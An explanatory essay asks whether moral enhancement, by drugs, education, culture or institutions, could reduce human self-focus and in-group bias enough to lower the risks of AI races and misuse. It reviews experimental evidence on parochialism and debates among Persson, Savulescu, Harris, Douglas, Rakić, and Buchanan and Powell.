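# Can humanity change its own psychology to improve its odds with advanced AI?

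## What self-focus and in-group bias are, and how they could affect AI

Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of people's moral motives, judgement or conduct. Teaching children to share is an example, and so would be a drug that made adults less aggressive. Philosophers have argued for nearly two decades about whether humanity needs more of it to survive its own inventions. The worry is that people care most about themselves and the groups they belong to, which did limited damage when weapons were weak but could do far more with technology that one state, company or person can turn against everybody. Most of the debate has concerned nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change, so its arguments need some adapting to apply to artificial intelligence.

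In a column on the progressive news site Common Dreams, the writer argues that businesses and governments are all hurrying to build AI because competitors will build it if they do not, and calls this "the logic of a global suicide pact". In the writer's view, laws against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would slow the damage, but rivals who feared falling behind would keep weakening or evading them. Lasting protection would therefore require global culture to shift from competition for money and power towards the wellbeing of the whole. The writer hopes the danger itself will motivate this change, but says little about how billions of people would make it. The column also does not distinguish commercial greed from national rivalry, although the two can rest on different dispositions.

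### Two dispositions that come apart

Self-focus means giving one's own interests much more weight and attention than others'. In-group bias means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, whether or not one is hostile to the outsiders. A soldier who dies for his country while burning a foreign village shows little self-focus but strong in-group bias, while a swindler who robs compatriots and foreigners alike shows the opposite.

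Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, put the difference into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a person's satisfaction with an outcome is

u = x + αy + γz

where x is the person's own payoff, y the payoff of a fellow group member and z that of an outsider. The weight on one's own payoff is 1. Someone with α near zero is selfish. Someone with γ below α favours the in-group, and if γ falls below zero the person will give something up to see outsiders lose. Parochial altruism, which is willingness to bear costs for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups, is a positive α with a negative γ. Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, so it requires both weights to equal 1. It is not enough that α and γ match, since a complete egoist has two matching zeros.

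Making people less selfish could increase their in-group bias, because that bias grows if α rises and γ stays the same. Böhm and colleagues found something similar among 193 supporters of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce local rivalry. Each fan divided money between a private pool and a pool that paid fellow supporters but cost rival fans money. Fans put more into the harmful pool if they favoured their own side more strongly and, independently, if they were more generous towards fellow supporters. The researchers then offered 425 American Democrats and Republicans an extra option that helped their own side and hurt nobody, and people who were both generous and tolerant tended to choose it. These effects are modest. Together with age and gender, the two dispositions accounted for 12 percent of the variation in harmful contributions among the football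 fans and 4 percent among the Americans.

In the German and American samples, generosity and tolerance were correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Among the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours across the border, the correlation was practically zero.

### How strong they are

The standard measure of self-focus is the dictator game, in which an experimenter gives one participant some money and lets them pass any part of it to a stranger, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would keep everything. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the published experiments and found that players gave away about 28 percent on average, while more than a third gave nothing. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and it held up, with the important exception that people give less if the rules also allow them to take money from the other player.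 Giving also drops by about half when even the experimenters cannot tell who gave what, and in one experiment it rose to 52 percent when players could identify the recipients and learn something about them. On average, then, people in these games are only partly self-focused, and the degree varies considerably with the circumstances.

In-group bias needs a different test, because a gift to a fellow group member mixes generosity with loyalty. The psychologist Henri Tajfel devised one in Bristol, with 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from a single school (Age of the Sage, *Henri Tajfel, experiments*). *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. The boys guessed how many dots they saw on a screen, or said which of two painters they preferred. The experimenters told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as "overestimators", but had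 actually assigned the groups at random. Each boy then chose among pairs of payments to two anonymous others. Because he never allocated anything to himself (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong), self-interest did not affect the choice.

The boys still favoured their own group, and sometimes chose to give it less money so that its lead over the other group would be wider. Tajfel reported this in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported the same favouritism with real rewards and penalties in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, later researchers have reproduced it fairly reliably, though mostly with university students from rich countries. A 2025 study of 20 countries found it in every one, at varying strength. The bias grows when members believe they share a common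 fate or when experimenters prime loyalty and competition, and it shrinks when experimenters stress equality.

The best single source on the size of the effect is *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of 212 experiments. It found that people cooperated more with their own group by 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32), on a scale where psychologists conventionally count 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The gap was only 0.19 in dictator games and similar set-ups, where a player's payoff does not depend on what the other does, but 0.42 where each player's result depended on the other's choice. That pattern casts some doubt on the idea that a group label alone explains the favouritism. People may favour fellow members partly because they expect them to return the favour.

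Nations are the groups that matter most in disputes over AI, and Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested for in-group bias between them in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. The 18,411 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each received 10 units and could pass any number to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever was passed. If both players kept everything, each ended with 10. If both gave everything, each ended with 20. If one kept everything and the other gave everything, the first ended with 30 and the second with nothing. The game is a small version of a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off if all parties do it. Each participant made twelve such decisions, with partners from the same nation, from another nation, or of unknown nationality.

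Participants gave away about 41 percent of their units, and they gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The average gap was d = 0.22. If the choices follow a bell curve, a random choice towards a compatriot would be more generous than a random choice towards someone else about 56 percent of the time. The gap was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. None of rule of law, religion or disease burden predicted its size, and it was no larger when participants expected their choices to become public. Individuals within a nation differed far more than nations did.

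Most of those participants played for imaginary money, though random payment in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference. Romano and colleagues attribute the gap to people favouring compatriots rather than wanting to harm foreigners, and Balliet and colleagues concluded the same about groups in general. A more serious limitation than the imaginary money is that a prisoner's dilemma does not let players pay to hurt someone, so it is poorly suited to detecting hatred. Böhm and colleagues used measurements better suited to that and also found little active hostility, with 94 percent of their observations falling outside the strongly parochial category.

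Psychologists at the University of Cologne studied people from 25 nations and found that participants valued foreigners' outcomes more when they saw the foreigners' nation as similar to their own (idw, *People like to share*, 2026).

### How altruism and hostility could have spread together

Parochial altruism combines helping one's own group with hostility toward other groups. Both traits seem to disadvantage the individual, since helpers take on burdens that free riders avoid, and people who fight their neighbours lose trade and risk death. Even so, *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents a model in which each trait helps the other survive.

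Each individual in the model is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. In each generation, an altruist contributes 0.01 to a common pool. That contribution returns 0.02, shared among all 26 members of the group, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what he put in. When two neighbouring groups meet in peace, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all of them are tolerant. In peacetime, tolerant non-altruists therefore gain the most and parochial altruists the least, and this selection within groups alone would nearly eliminate parochial altruists.

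In the model, war changes how well each type does. The probability that two groups meet peacefully is the tolerant share of one multiplied by the tolerant share of the other, so two groups that are each 90 percent tolerant still have a 19 percent chance of a hostile meeting. Only parochial altruists will fight, because parochials who are not altruists refuse to risk their lives for others. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, so if one group has 60 percent fighters and the other has 40 percent, one hostile meeting in five leads to war. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take over its land.

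Groups whose members are both altruistic and parochial start wars and win them, and the wars spread both traits faster than selection within the group removes them. Without parochialism, altruists would have no wars to win, and free riders would displace them. Parochial people who weren't altruistic would miss the benefits of peace with other groups and never fight. A fighter would still leave more descendants by changing type, so fighting is altruistic in the strict sense.

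Over thousands of simulated generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population rarely switched between them, but a switch could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The warlike state required war deaths of only 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles drew from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

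Researchers dispute how much of this describes real human history. Choi and Bowles wrote that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching can readily redirect or override parochialism. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible, after heavy criticism of its assumptions. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations of human cooperation that don't require war, namely shared child-rearing and the demands of foraging.

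The theory may still hold in a cultural form, in which conflict changes what people want within a lifetime or a few generations, but tests of this are mixed. Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own people than those who lived days away, but no more biased against the enemy. Americans showed more bias in whichever pairing of groups they saw as most in conflict, but no more generosity. The original model can't explain the American result, because it assumes a person is equally parochial towards every outsider. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to change people, since a bias that varies with perceived conflict is at least not fixed.

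### Three routes to danger from AI

Advanced AI here means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans at most intellectual work, including AI research. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. Some researchers think it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Self-focus and in-group bias could add to that danger through the developers and states racing to build such systems. An executive may cut safety work for profit or glory, and an official may do the same out of devotion to a country. But people with ordinary motives can also end up in a race that none of them wanted, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so character may not be the only cause. Researchers could use formal models of races and surveys of attitudes to AI rivals to study how much rivalry adds to the incentives.

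Public attitudes matter because people reward or punish their leaders. A government that accepts limits on its own AI companies for the sake of people everywhere asks its voters to give something up for a benefit they share with foreigners. Romano and colleagues suggest that national parochialism may obstruct global public goods, and they give pandemics and the environment as examples. Applying this to AI safety is an inference, and a gap of d = 0.22 in a game with small stakes is weak evidence of how people would vote on a treaty.

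Individuals could also misuse AI, for instance to help build a weapon. Average psychology is almost no guide to this risk, because a change that made the typical person kinder might shift public opinion without affecting the few people whose α and γ are at or below zero. Averages are also a poor guide, though less so, to a race in which a few hundred executives and officials make the decisions.

Writers who accept that there is such a problem have given five main answers. Advocates of moral bioenhancement would change people's motives with drugs, brain stimulation, or genetic selection or editing. Others, including the Common Dreams columnist, would use education and culture to widen the circle of people we care about. A third group would build institutions that give people reason to act safely even if they remain selfish and partial. A fourth would prioritise better reasoning, either through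 cognitive enhancement, which improves memory, reasoning or intelligence but not motives, or through artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems meant to help users make better moral judgements. A fifth would leave human partiality alone, because they think that attachment to one's own people is worth keeping or that trying to remove it would be worse than the bias.

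## The case for changing moral motives by biomedical means

Moral bioenhancement is the most radical of these five answers. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, proposed it in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and expanded on it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Between the two, Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, restated the argument to answer the bioethicist John Harris. Its main premises are these:

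1. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Technology is putting mass harm within reach of smaller and smaller groups, and eventually of individuals.
3. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, and it copes badly with huge societies and powerful technology.
4. Moral teaching has improved people far more slowly than science has increased their power.
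5. Moral dispositions have a biological basis, so biomedical means could in principle strengthen them.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientists should look for biomedical means of changing moral motives, and that people should use them alongside moral education. They most want to prevent "Ultimate Harm", which they define as making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A few states acquired the power to cause it with nuclear weapons in the mid-twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire that power this century, and they think some people in so large a group will almost certainly want to use it.

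### How strong the premises are

Harris called the first premise "manifestly absurd". He pointed out that someone who stops a terrorist attack can save many lives, and that a vaccine can save as many people as the disease used to kill. Persson and Savulescu reply that chances to save many lives are much rarer than chances to do harm. A driver in a busy city could kill several pedestrians on any day, but most drivers will never have the chance to save that many. People can prevent deaths on that scale only when a threat already exists and they happen to be able to stop it. The World Health Organization needed ten years, and access to every country, to eradicate smallpox. A group that released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster and with less medical knowledge.

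Persson and Savulescu add a second, less convincing argument. They argue that a killer takes away all the good in the victim's future, but a rescuer can't claim credit for all of that good, because it also depends on many other conditions. Yet they define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the act. If a lifeguard saves a swimmer who then lives happily for forty years, the swimmer would otherwise have had none of those years. By that definition, the rescue did as much good as killing the swimmer would have done harm. The premise holds without this argument, because it only requires that people have more opportunities to harm than to save.

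Persson and Savulescu base their claim about moral psychology on evolutionary history, much as Choi and Bowles did for parochial altruism. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) lists habits of feeling that they attribute to natural selection. People care most about family and friends, feel more for one visible victim than for thousands they only read about, care less about events that are further off, and feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell had argued that group-based morality fades where people no longer feel threatened by outsiders. Persson and Savulescu reply that nepotism flourishes even in palaces, and that Buchanan and Powell's point doesn't affect most of the habits on the list.

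The evidence about moral teaching is thinner. Persson and Savulescu say that people have improved little morally since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with technology. They suggest this is because knowing what is right does not by itself motivate people enough to do it. But they also cite Steven Pinker's estimate that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society, they would have killed two billion people rather than 100 million. This large improvement happened without biomedical help, whether because people's motives changed or because states restrained them. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so destructive that one outbreak of violence could now end all life.

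Persson and Savulescu point out that identical twins tend to have a similar sense of justice, and that women on average seem to show more empathy and less physical aggression than men. They infer that biomedical treatment could make men more like women, or more like the men who already resemble women in these ways. But a trait can have a biological basis without anyone knowing how to change it safely, and only trials can show whether a given drug or genetic method works. In 2011 they admitted that usable techniques were not imminent and would quite possibly come too late.

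In-group bias raises a further difficulty. By 2017, Persson and Savulescu distinguished how strongly people care about others from how unevenly they spread that care. They thought future biomedical means might strengthen people's care for others but saw no prospect of any that would spread it more evenly, so they looked to education and institutions to limit partiality. In the notation of the previous section, a drug might raise α, the weight on fellow group members, by more than γ, the weight on outsiders, widening the gap. The kind of treatment they considered most feasible would therefore do more to reduce self-focus than rivalry between groups.

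By then their claims for biomedical methods had also become more modest. In their 2008 paper they had written that biomedical and genetic means "may be much more effective" than traditional ones at improving people thoroughly and quickly (quoted in Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, 2014). In 2017 Persson and Savulescu declined to rank the methods and said they had never offered a "magic bullet". They called their proposal cautious, saying that biomedical enhancement would probably be one indispensable part of a wider programme that also includes education, institutional reform and moral reasoning. They added that they were not confident anyone would find safe and effective means in the foreseeable future.

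### Applying the argument to AI

Persson and Savulescu wrote most of this with threats other than AI in mind. In 2011 they listed the deployment of artificial intelligence, along with biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism, among technologies that might let many people destroy life on Earth, but they did not explain how AI would do it. Their worked examples were viruses and nuclear bombs. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes a passage from *Unfit for the Future* in which they fear that democracies will fail to stop climate change, and that scarcity will then make war more likely. The 2017 paper is mainly about climate change and global poverty.

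Their later work doesn't fill the gap. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) argues against the philosopher William MacAskill's optimism about the far future. It discusses nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, but not AI. Savulescu has written about AI elsewhere, but as a means of moral improvement. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, considers whether using technologies such as AI to become a better person makes the achievement less valuable.

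In Executive Function's *The God Test*, a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, he makes the connection more directly. Wright argues that governing AI successfully may require a modest moral upgrade across society, including individual efforts to restrain the biases and tribal instincts that hinder cooperation, especially between the United States and China. His diagnosis is close to Persson and Savulescu's, but his proposal falls well short of calling for drugs or gene editing.

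The premises fit some AI dangers better than others. The claim that harming is easier than benefiting applies fairly directly to someone who uses an AI system to help build a weapon. In the 2024 paper, Persson and Savulescu also extend the claim to people who mean no harm. They grant MacAskill that people rarely do something bad for its own sake. But they argue that complex systems have many more ways to break down than to work well, so people pursuing gains for themselves and those close to them can easily cause disaster by mistake or as a side effect. An example, though not one they give, would be a company that rushes out an AI system it does not fully understand.

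In the same paper they say that nobody has invented a device that does as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Many supporters of advanced AI expect it to do that much good. If they are right, the comparison becomes less one-sided, although extinction would be permanent and even an enormous benefit could later be lost.

The claim that ever smaller groups can cause mass harm fits the use of AI better than its development. Anyone with access to a capable system might misuse it, but only a few companies and states have the money and computing power to train the most capable ones.

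Persson and Savulescu's account of psychology needs more adjustment to fit AI. They use it to explain why voters in rich countries do so little about climate change and poverty, which mostly harm people other than those who would have to make sacrifices. An AI catastrophe could kill the voters and their children, so even quite selfish people would have reason to support limits on AI if they believed in the danger and trusted rival countries to accept the same limits. A lack of altruism does not explain why people might not believe in the danger. In-group bias could well make it harder to trust rival countries, so this part of the diagnosis applies to AI better than the claim that people don't care enough about strangers and future generations.

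They also assume that nobody can reverse the growth of humanity's destructive power. Since faster science might produce moral enhancers sooner, they think they could not coherently recommend pausing cognitive enhancement. This reasoning gives only limited support to AI development, because governments could restrict the most dangerous AI systems while biomedical research continued. Researchers would then lose whatever help those systems would have given them.

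### Douglas's weaker claim

Thomas Douglas's paper *Moral Enhancement* appeared in the same 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* as Persson and Savulescu's. Specker and colleagues trace the debate to those two papers, and their review includes 85 articles found by April 2014. Douglas argues only that it is sometimes permissible for people to improve their own motives by biomedical means, which doesn't require the premises about catastrophe.

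Douglas's main examples are counter-moral emotions, feelings that get in the way of good motives or clear moral reasoning. They include a strong aversion to people of another race and an impulse towards violence. Someone with such a feeling might want to treat others fairly but keep failing. Douglas imagines a treatment that weakens the feeling, works as intended, has no bad side effects, and goes only to people who choose it. He sees no good reason to forbid it. According to Specker and colleagues, he thinks people should refuse to accept their own bad motives and should want to change.

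He was arguing against the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* explains that critics often call enhancement cheating or unfair to others. This objection makes sense for an athlete who takes a drug to beat competitors, but it is much less plausible if the drug makes the user treat others better.

Because the claim is so limited, it is much easier to defend than Persson and Savulescu's, but it also implies much less. It does not require agreement on a complete moral theory, since most theories condemn racial hatred, although a person still has to judge which of their feelings are at fault. On Douglas's view, the head of an AI company who knew that hatred of a competitor was distorting his decisions would be allowed to take a drug to reduce it, but nobody would have a duty to do so. This permission would reduce the danger from AI only if enough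 of the relevant people took such drugs.

### Should enhancement be compulsory?

Persson and Savulescu originally went much further, concluding in 2008 that any safe moral enhancers should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in Gibson 2020, *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). They reasoned that the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to want it.

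Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of Ultimate Harm if they could get it. A world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding over a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. A treatment that reformed half of them would lower this only to 98 percent, and one that reformed nine in ten would lower it to 55 percent. A voluntary programme that missed the most dangerous people would therefore achieve very little against this threat.

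The same numbers also weaken the case for compulsory treatment, which would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in hiding and in hostile countries. A state that could find and treat every would-be mass murderer could probably also keep them away from the weapon, which seems simpler.

Harris's best-known objection is that moral bioenhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, which he calls the "freedom to fall". He thinks people show no virtue in doing what they have to do. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that gets them to do what they think is right more often would leave them as free as someone who is naturally good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully control them either. Persson and Savulescu expect treated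 people to go on acting for reasons, just as the most moral people do now. In the interview *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025), Savulescu adds that nobody calls women less free because they are more empathetic, and that nobody would object if men became more empathetic by reading Tolstoy.

This answers Harris's point about virtue well, but the second half of the dilemma creates a problem for compulsion. If free choice limits what the treatment can do, some treated people will still choose to do wrong, and a compulsory programme would not provide the near-complete protection that was the reason for making it compulsory.

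Savulescu accepts that some interventions would remove freedom. He and Persson imagined a "God machine" that removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it forms. In the 2025 interview he says such a machine might be worth having if it prevented the murder or rape of children. He also says the machine is a thought experiment, meant to test whether freedom must always take priority. Real versions would make mistakes, as courts do, and people could misuse them.

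In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) call the device a "police machine" and ask who would control it. Even an elected government would be deciding what its citizens may want. This objection is stronger than Harris's because it does not depend on any theory of free will. People can reasonably object to officials choosing their motives even if they can still choose their actions.

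Vojin Rakić, a bioethicist in Belgrade, agrees that humanity may need moral bioenhancement to survive, but he wants it to be voluntary and to supplement compulsory education. He argues that a state that forced enhancement on everyone would itself inflict a kind of Ultimate Harm, because freedom is so central to human life. According to Gibson, Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody has unlimited freedom, and that some restrictions people never chose, such as an aversion to hurting others, are good for them. Rakić answered that people either have free will or don't, and that compulsory enhancement would push them below the threshold for having it.

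Rakić and the astronomer Milan Ćirković present voluntary enhancement as a way to avoid both extinction and totalitarian rule. They fear that governments will otherwise need extreme surveillance to stop small groups from building pathogens in hidden laboratories. Their proposed enhancement would make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty more. The obvious weakness is that someone planning to release a pathogen is unlikely to volunteer.

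Gibson tries to solve this problem with an analogy to herd immunity. When enough people are vaccinated, an infection has fewer people to spread to, so even the unvaccinated are safer. Good and bad conduct also spread from person to person, so Gibson suggests that voluntary enhancement above some threshold could improve the behaviour of people who never took it. The argument assumes that an effective treatment exists and that people agree on what counts as moral. Even then, it does not deal with the lone attacker, since one person uninfluenced by others' good conduct would be enough to carry out an attack. The analogy may be more useful for thinking about AI companies, where engineers and managers learn from their colleagues which shortcuts are acceptable. Persson and Savulescu seem to have stopped insisting on compulsion. Gibson says they have moved away from it, while Rakić and Ćirković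 note that they have not opposed it.

### Would selfish people choose to become less selfish?

If people are too selfish to manage their technology, they may also be too selfish to adopt a treatment for selfishness. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, raises a version of this worry about institutions. He thinks a worldwide body would have to run any moral enhancement programme. If people write the programme's rules before anyone is treated, their moral defects will affect the rules. If the treatment comes first, untreated people will have to supervise it. And if untreated people can do either job well, the programme looks less necessary.

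Owen Schaefer points out in a comment on Andersson's post that the objection, stated this generally, would also rule out moral education, since flawed adults run schools too. Andersson accepts this but says that education is less risky. Schaefer also thinks that Persson and Savulescu need only claim that people are fallible. If people usually judge well and occasionally fail catastrophically, they can use their ordinary judgement to set up a programme that makes the failures rarer, just as they already pass laws to regulate their own behaviour.

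The best reply to the worry about individuals is that the circularity is not complete, because people can want better motives than the ones they act on. Another reader of Andersson's post compares such people to smokers who want to quit, can't manage it, and buy nicotine patches. Someone who behaves selfishly when tempted may decide, at a calmer moment, to take something that would weaken the temptation. This fits what Persson and Savulescu mean by moral enhancement, which is mainly a stronger motive to do what one already thinks is right. It also fits Douglas's example of a person who is ashamed of a prejudice.

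How far this helps depends on whether people are weak-willed or disagree that they should be more impartial. Andersson replies that a racist usually acts on his beliefs and doesn't regret them. Making him more committed to his moral judgements would make him worse. Likewise, an official who sincerely believes that his country must build advanced AI before its rivals do might push the race harder if his moral motivation were stronger. Strengthening moral motivation therefore helps with people who already think they should be more impartial, but not with committed nationalists or the malicious few who led Persson and Savulescu to propose compulsion.

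The comparison with smoking also overlooks that smokers expect to be better off when they quit, while people who become more altruistic can expect to give more away. In 2017 Persson and Savulescu made a similar point against reformers who rely on institutions, arguing that voters in rich democracies were unlikely to elect politicians who would make them sacrifice for the poor and for future generations. Voters have the same reason to refuse an enhancement if they foresee that it would make them willing to accept those sacrifices. Persson and Savulescu come close to conceding this when they say they are not at all confident that people would take up enhancement widely or quickly enough, but they reply that their critics' institutional reforms face the same difficulty.

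People may also hesitate to undergo moral enhancement because they do not trust others to do the same, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Romano and colleagues used. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, reports a related fear that unenhanced societies would dominate or exploit enhanced ones. A government might likewise worry that making its AI researchers more scrupulous would give a rival the lead. Kudlek doubts that people would volunteer on a massive scale, and observes that low uptake would again raise the question of whether to make enhancement compulsory.

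One commenter on Andersson's post suggests that ordinary career incentives could solve the problem. Patients would prefer enhanced doctors and banks would prefer enhanced staff, so people would take the treatment to get better jobs, even if they already thought themselves moral enough. They would also be better people outside work, including when they vote. Another commenter replied that employers do not always want impartial staff, since a company may prefer loyalty and a government may prefer patriotism. If AI companies and defence ministries hired on that basis, they would be paying people to become more partial to their own side.

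## The case for education and culture

Persson and Savulescu turned to biology partly because they thought moral teaching was too slow. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, share their alarm about nuclear war, terrorism and climate change, and accept for the sake of argument that partiality is an evolved trait. But they reject the inference that culture can therefore do little about it. Many evolved traits develop differently in different surroundings, so knowing that a disposition evolved doesn't tell us how fixed it is.

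Some conservative writers also assume a fixed tribal nature, but conclude that people should scale back their moral ideals to fit it. Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht University, explains that this pessimism is tempting because evolution fitted people to the Pleistocene, and the world that moral reformers hope to build resembles it even less than the present one does. In their article *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell reply to the pessimists that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, which people develop when their surroundings seem dangerous. If they are right, much of this hostility would never develop in safe surroundings, so education and culture would not have to suppress a permanent instinct.

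### How threat brings out exclusion

Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so fleas in safe water do better without it, and natural selection has produced fleas that can develop either way. Buchanan and Powell think human morality works similarly, though it varies by degree instead of taking one of two forms.

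Among early humans, hostility to outsiders protected a group from raids, unfamiliar infections and newcomers who took without contributing, but it also lost the group trade, marriage partners and military allies. Whether caution or openness worked better varied by time and place, so selection would have favoured people who could adjust. Children who grew up amid violence between groups, competition for scarce resources or frequent infectious disease would tend to develop an exclusivist morality, which limits serious concern to the group. Where these conditions were rare, an inclusivist morality, which extends concern to outsiders, had room to develop.

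People also learn about danger from one another, which is safer than finding out for themselves but lets false alarms spread. They tend to err towards too much suspicion. Evolution would have favoured this because trusting a murderous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a friendly one only meant a lost opportunity. Buchanan and Powell cite research suggesting that people readily generalise from one dangerous outsider to the whole group but rarely do so from an admirable one.

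Buchanan and Powell call inclusivist morality, which extends concern to strangers, a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have largely escaped the harsh conditions of prehistory. Besides security, people need incentives to cooperate with strangers, which markets can provide, and the freedom and education to question the moral rules they grew up with. Even then, old norms can last a long time. The honour culture of the American South, which Buchanan and Powell trace to livestock herders from lawless regions, has long outlived the conditions that made violent retaliation useful.

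The evidence for the theory is broad but not very strong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets proposed fairer splits than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell also cite correlations between infectious disease and xenophobia, and between economic downturns and racism. But *Neighbours and relatives*, a paper on how to test causal claims about culture, shows that many such correlations may arise because neighbouring cultures resemble each other in many ways.

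Two findings fail to support the theory. Romano and colleagues found that disease burden and the rule of law did not predict national favouritism, and Nyangatom living near hostile neighbours were no more biased against the enemy than those living farther away. Buchanan and Powell could reply to the first finding that favouritism towards one's own group evolved before hostility to outsiders and varies less with circumstances. But experiments suggest that favouritism is far more common than hostility, so if this reply is right, making people more secure would have a limited effect.

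Favouritism towards relatives, which Persson and Savulescu raised as an objection, is a harder case. Buchanan and Powell concede that threats from outsiders do not explain it, but answer that people in secure societies have come to see nepotism as wrong and have written rules against it, some of which work well. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on moral criticism and enforcement, with only an indirect role for the mechanism that resembles the flea's armour.

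### What the theory predicts about AI

Buchanan and Powell's account of moral regression has fairly clear implications for AI, though they do not discuss it. If AI caused mass unemployment, people competing for fewer jobs would face real scarcity, which should make them less generous to outsiders. Politicians could make this worse by blaming foreigners for job losses caused by machines. Buchanan and Powell describe an earlier case, in which prominent figures on the American right blamed the decline of manufacturing on unfair foreign trade and left out automation. On this theory, protecting the incomes of people who lost their work should also protect relations between countries, if people trusted the protection to last.

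War scares would have a similar effect. A government that warns of a rival's coming lead in AI tells its citizens that a hostile group threatens them, and they may react the same way whether or not the warning is accurate. Buchanan and Powell's closest historical parallel is nationalist social Darwinism, the belief that nations are locked in an unlimited struggle in which the losers face subjugation or extinction. Leaders who believed this had reason to strike before their rivals grew too strong. The leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan acted on this belief, which wrecked the institutions that had supported peace and made the world more like the one they had imagined. Even defensive measures can start such a spiral if the other side takes them for preparations to attack. The belief that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate all the others could have the same effect, although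 nobody can yet be sure that it is false.

The theory also predicts that if AI helped to cure infectious diseases and made nearly everyone richer, later generations would grow up more open to outsiders. But fear can spread much faster than openness. Outbreaks such as Ebola have alarmed people in rich countries far from the disease, while much of the effect of security comes from changing how children grow up. Governments might therefore need to agree on limits to AI just when their citizens were least inclined to trust foreigners. No one knows how large any of these effects would be.

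Buchanan and Powell's programme has three main parts. The first is to make people physically and economically secure through markets, the rule of law, democracy and institutions that settle disputes peacefully. The second is to reduce disease through sanitation, vaccination and health care. The third is to stop propagandists from inventing outside threats, which requires better ways for the public to judge whom to believe. Buchanan and Powell doubt that any drug could correct the web of beliefs that leads someone to dismiss climate change as a hoax. A drug would presumably do no better with someone who wrongly dismissed a danger from AI or wrongly believed that a rival was about to attack.

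They would add moral education, such as teaching children not to assume that all members of a group share a hidden nature. But schools can also narrow people's concern. A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany told them to instil the Golden Rule and to explain that it applied only to racial comrades.

### Reasoning and virtue

Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks altruism began with evolved concern for relatives and for people who return favours, and that reasoning then extended it to others. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" is not a reason others will accept. Someone who offers a better justification has already begun to treat his own interests as one set among many. He can then ask why the interests of his own tribe should count for more than another tribe's. Singer compares reasoning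 to an escalator, because people who step onto it may travel further than they intended. He thinks the argument leads to equal consideration for every being that can suffer, including animals.

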